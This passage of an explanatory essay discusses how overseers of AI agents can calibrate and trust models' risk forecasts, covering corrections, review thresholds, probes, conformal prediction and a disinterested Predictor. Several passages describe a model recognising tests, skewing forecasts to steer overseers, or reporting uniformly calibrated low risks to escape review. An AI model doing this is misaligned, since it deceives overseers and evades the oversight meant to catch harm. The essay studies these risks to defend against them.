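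Simpler corrections need less data but fix fewer problems. Changing the intercept multiplies the odds of every forecast by the same factor, which can fix the average without producing negative probabilities, as subtraction can. Changing the slope as well can fix forecasts that are generally too extreme. According to Van Calster and colleagues, neither correction guarantees moderate calibration. A self-prediction of exactly 0% also has odds of zero, so multiplying can't change it. Relabeling still works, since the overseer can replace "0%" with the measured rate for such cases.

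All of this assumes that each forecast keeps corresponding to the same actual rate. Foster and Hart show that an overseer can make the correction as outcomes come in, by replacing each forecast with how often the event happened on previous occasions when the forecaster gave that forecast. In the long run, this does as well as the best fixed replacement for each forecast, even if someone chooses the outcomes to defeat it. But it can adjust slowly when the rate changes. Suppose a model has predicted "1%" 1,000 times and the event happened in 5% of those cases. If an update then raises the rate to 20%, the running average will have risen only to about 6.4% after another 100 cases.

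Medicine has many examples of such shifts. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for coronary artery disease. Of the patients used to develop it, 31% had the disease, compared with 44% of patients in Innsbruck. The model's risk estimates for the Innsbruck patients were too high and too extreme, although the higher rate of disease might have suggested they would be too low. Someone who knows that the setting has changed may therefore still not know the direction of the new error.

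Test records can't correct a bias that appears only in use, as when a model behaves well in tests because it recognizes them.

### Acts that can't be undone

Averages give little comfort when an agent asks to do one thing that nobody can reverse. Suppose the harm would cost a million times as much as a review, so that the threshold is one in a million. The agent puts the risk at one in ten million. The overseer is 99% sure that such forecasts are about right, but thinks there is a 1% chance that this one is worthless and the true risk is one in ten. The overall risk is then

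0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.1,

or about one in a thousand. That is a thousand times the threshold, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the forecast. If the agent had said one in a billion, the answer would have been practically the same. The doubt itself would have to shrink to less than about one in 100,000 before the agent's number mattered.

Here the overseer needs an upper bound on the risk and a good reason to believe it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a forecaster should consider several explanations of the same evidence, because settling on one can make it wrong and overconfident. For example, an agent that passes every test might never attack, or it might have recognized the tests. A cautious bound has to allow for both possibilities.

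Test runs alone can seldom support a bound of one in a million, because that would take too many clean runs. It will often be easier to reduce the harm. If the overseer makes a backup first, the deletion can be reversed, and an ordinary forecast may be good enough.

### Should forecasts err on the side of caution?

A model doesn't need to overstate its risks to guard against missed harms, because the threshold for review already does this. It is 0.02 instead of 0.5 because missing a harm is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary review. An overseer who wants a further margin can lower the threshold to 0.01, which has the same effect as doubling every forecast but is visible to everyone.

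An undisclosed margin in the forecast also multiplies any margin the overseer adds. If the model triples its forecasts and an overseer who doesn't know this divides the threshold by three, the combined margin is ninefold instead of the intended threefold. Two overseers who weigh errors differently can both use an unbiased forecast, but a forecast inflated to suit one of them will mislead the other.

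Overstating a risk can lead an overseer to review cases that aren't worth reviewing, even when overstatement looks safe. For a case with a rate of 0.005, a review takes effort valued at 1 and prevents an expected harm of 0.25. Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar effect in medicine, comparing two British models that predict heart disease and strokes over ten years. The models discriminated almost equally well, but one was well calibrated and the other overstated the risk. With the usual treatment threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the other would select 206.

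The objection is stronger for irreversible acts, where the overseer wants a number that errs on the high side. But the overseer can ask for an upper limit alongside a best estimate, and check how often the actual value exceeds that limit. Models would need to get better at this, since the true scores in Cole and colleagues' study fell outside the models' ranges far more often than they should have.

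### When acting on a forecast hides the outcome

If an overseer blocks an act because of a high forecast, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. The records then cover only the acts the overseer allowed, so a model whose high forecasts are all false alarms will never be corrected.

Training on such records is worse, because the forecast affects its own score. Suppose the overseer reviews every case with a forecast above 0.02, the reviews prevent all harm, and the developer records each reviewed case as "no harm". If a case has a 0.001 chance of harm without review, a truthful forecast has an expected squared error of about 0.001. If the model instead reports slightly more than 0.02, the review prevents any harm and the error is only about 0.0004. The same report also scores better than the truthful one when the chance of harm without review is 0.05 or 0.5. Training on the Brier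 score would therefore push nearly every forecast to just above the threshold, and the overseer could no longer tell dangerous cases from almost harmless ones.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example of this distortion causing direct harm. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be accurate, because any forecast over 70% leads to care that lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves the risk at 90%. The forecast with the best score is exactly 70%, because it is as close to 90% as a forecast can get without triggering the extra care.

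The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each course of action, and choose the better course. But it can score only the forecast for the course it takes. Suppose an overseer wants the plan most likely to succeed, and plan A has a 50% chance and plan B a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the overseer picks A and the forecaster's logarithmic score averages −0.69. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 20% chance, the overseer picks B, whose outcome is easier to predict, which raises the forecaster's average score to −0.56.

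One known remedy is to choose at random occasionally, so that every option has some chance of being tried. But few people would let an agent attack a real system just to collect data, and if the chance of choosing such an option is very small, the data take very long to collect. Hudson proposes having two or more forecasters compete, scoring each on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Steering the overseer toward a more predictable plan then helps all the forecasters equally, so none improves its score by doing it. The main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and the experiments use a toy environment. Copies of one model might also make the same errors or cooperate, which would weaken the competition.

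For AI agents, there is often a simpler way to get the outcome. A reviewer can read a proposed command before it runs and record whether it would have done harm. Some harms, such as a subtle flaw in a program, go unnoticed for a long time, so the overseer can also review a random sample of the cases with low forecasts of harm.

A model can steer an overseer's decisions even when its forecasts are calibrated. Suppose 90 cases have a rate of 0.01 and ten have a rate of 0.10. The model could avoid review by reporting 0.019 for all 100. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated because 0.019 is the average rate, and they all fall below the 0.02 threshold for review. If the model had reported each case's own rate, the overseer would have reviewed the ten risky cases, spending 10 to prevent an expected harm of 50. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) examines this kind of relationship,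 between a sender who must stay calibrated and a receiver who acts on the forecasts, and confirms that even a sender with no knowledge of the process can stay calibrated.

*Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* warns that better self-knowledge might also help a misaligned model. This is a reason to prefer outside measurements to self-predictions when both predict the behavior equally well.

### Reading the forecast from the model's activations

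An overseer with access to a model's internals can try to predict its behavior without asking it anything. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict how Llama 3.1 8B would behave throughout its response. The probes used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

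They then used *conformal prediction*, a family of methods for turning a classifier's scores into predictions with a known error rate. On prompts held out of training, they looked for the lowest confidence cutoff above which the probe was right at least 90% of the time. In use, the probe makes a prediction only when its confidence is above the cutoff. Otherwise it abstains, and the model answers as usual.

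| Behavior | Share of cases with a prediction |
|---|---|
| Refusing malicious requests | 83% |
| Declining unanswerable questions (two datasets) | 44% and 15% |
| Expressing low confidence | Typically about 4% |

The predictions about refusing and declining were right more than 90% of the time. Accuracy fell as low as 84% for failures to follow a required data format, and the probe abstained every time on one of three datasets. The probes did worse when responses were long, and they were close to chance at predicting wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The later conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system built on the probes cut successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) by 91%.

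The abstentions are useful because an overseer can send those cases to a person. But a threshold of 0.02 requires predictions to be right in at least 98% of the cases that go through unreviewed, so a 90% accuracy target is far too low. Ashok and May found that the share of cases with a prediction shrank toward zero as they required more confidence.

The mathematical guarantee also requires the test cases and the later cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A model update, a new kind of user, or a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test would break that condition. Conformal bounds therefore have the same weakness as other corrections based on records, but they have the advantage of not depending on the model's own statements.

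The timing of a warning also matters when a probe monitors the model as it works. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested probes meant to warn that a model is about to get stuck in a loop of repeated text. On a Mistral model, the probes detected 99% of the failures, but the typical first alarm came after the loop had begun. On two other models, they warned in advance more than half the time. A late alarm can still save computing time, but it can't prevent a failure such as the deletion of a database.

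### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving forecasting to a separate system. This Predictor would estimate probabilities for statements about the world, including statements about the harm an action would cause. It would learn from a fixed body of evidence, and its training, which the paper calls *consequence-invariant*, would never reward or penalize it for what happened after someone used its forecasts. In the hospital example, such a predictor would have nothing to gain from the forecast of 70%, because no reward would depend on what the hospital did next.

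Other software would propose the actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. A deployment layer would permit the patch only after comparing the predicted harm with preset thresholds.

In Bengio and colleagues' version, the guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an output with the log-odds if it withholds it, and blocks the release when the increase reaches a limit. Unlike the review rule, this can block an output that adds little expected harm and allow one that adds much more. Suppose the limit is 1. An output that raised the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 would increase the log-odds by 2.3 and be blocked. One that raised the risk from 30% to 40% would increase them by only 0.44 and be released, although it adds far more expected harm. The rule suits situations where the risk is normally tiny and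 any large relative increase is suspicious. An overseer weighing expected harm would also want a limit on the absolute increase. The comparison also assumes that doing nothing is safe, and Bengio and colleagues note that other situations need separate analysis.

They argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that training which never rewards it for consequences is unlikely to produce one. Their accuracy guarantee applies to typical questions. After any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident about particular ones, so they recommend setting the threshold conservatively. An overseer judging a single irreversible act still faces the earlier problem of how far to trust one number.

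The proposal also describes requirements for such a system, not a finished one. LawZero, the organization that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 to develop it, was still building it in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

An outside predictor may be nearly as accurate as the model itself, since Blandfort and Pawar's models predicted one another about as well as they predicted themselves. But if a model behaves unusually, even an honest outside predictor would need records of how that model behaves.
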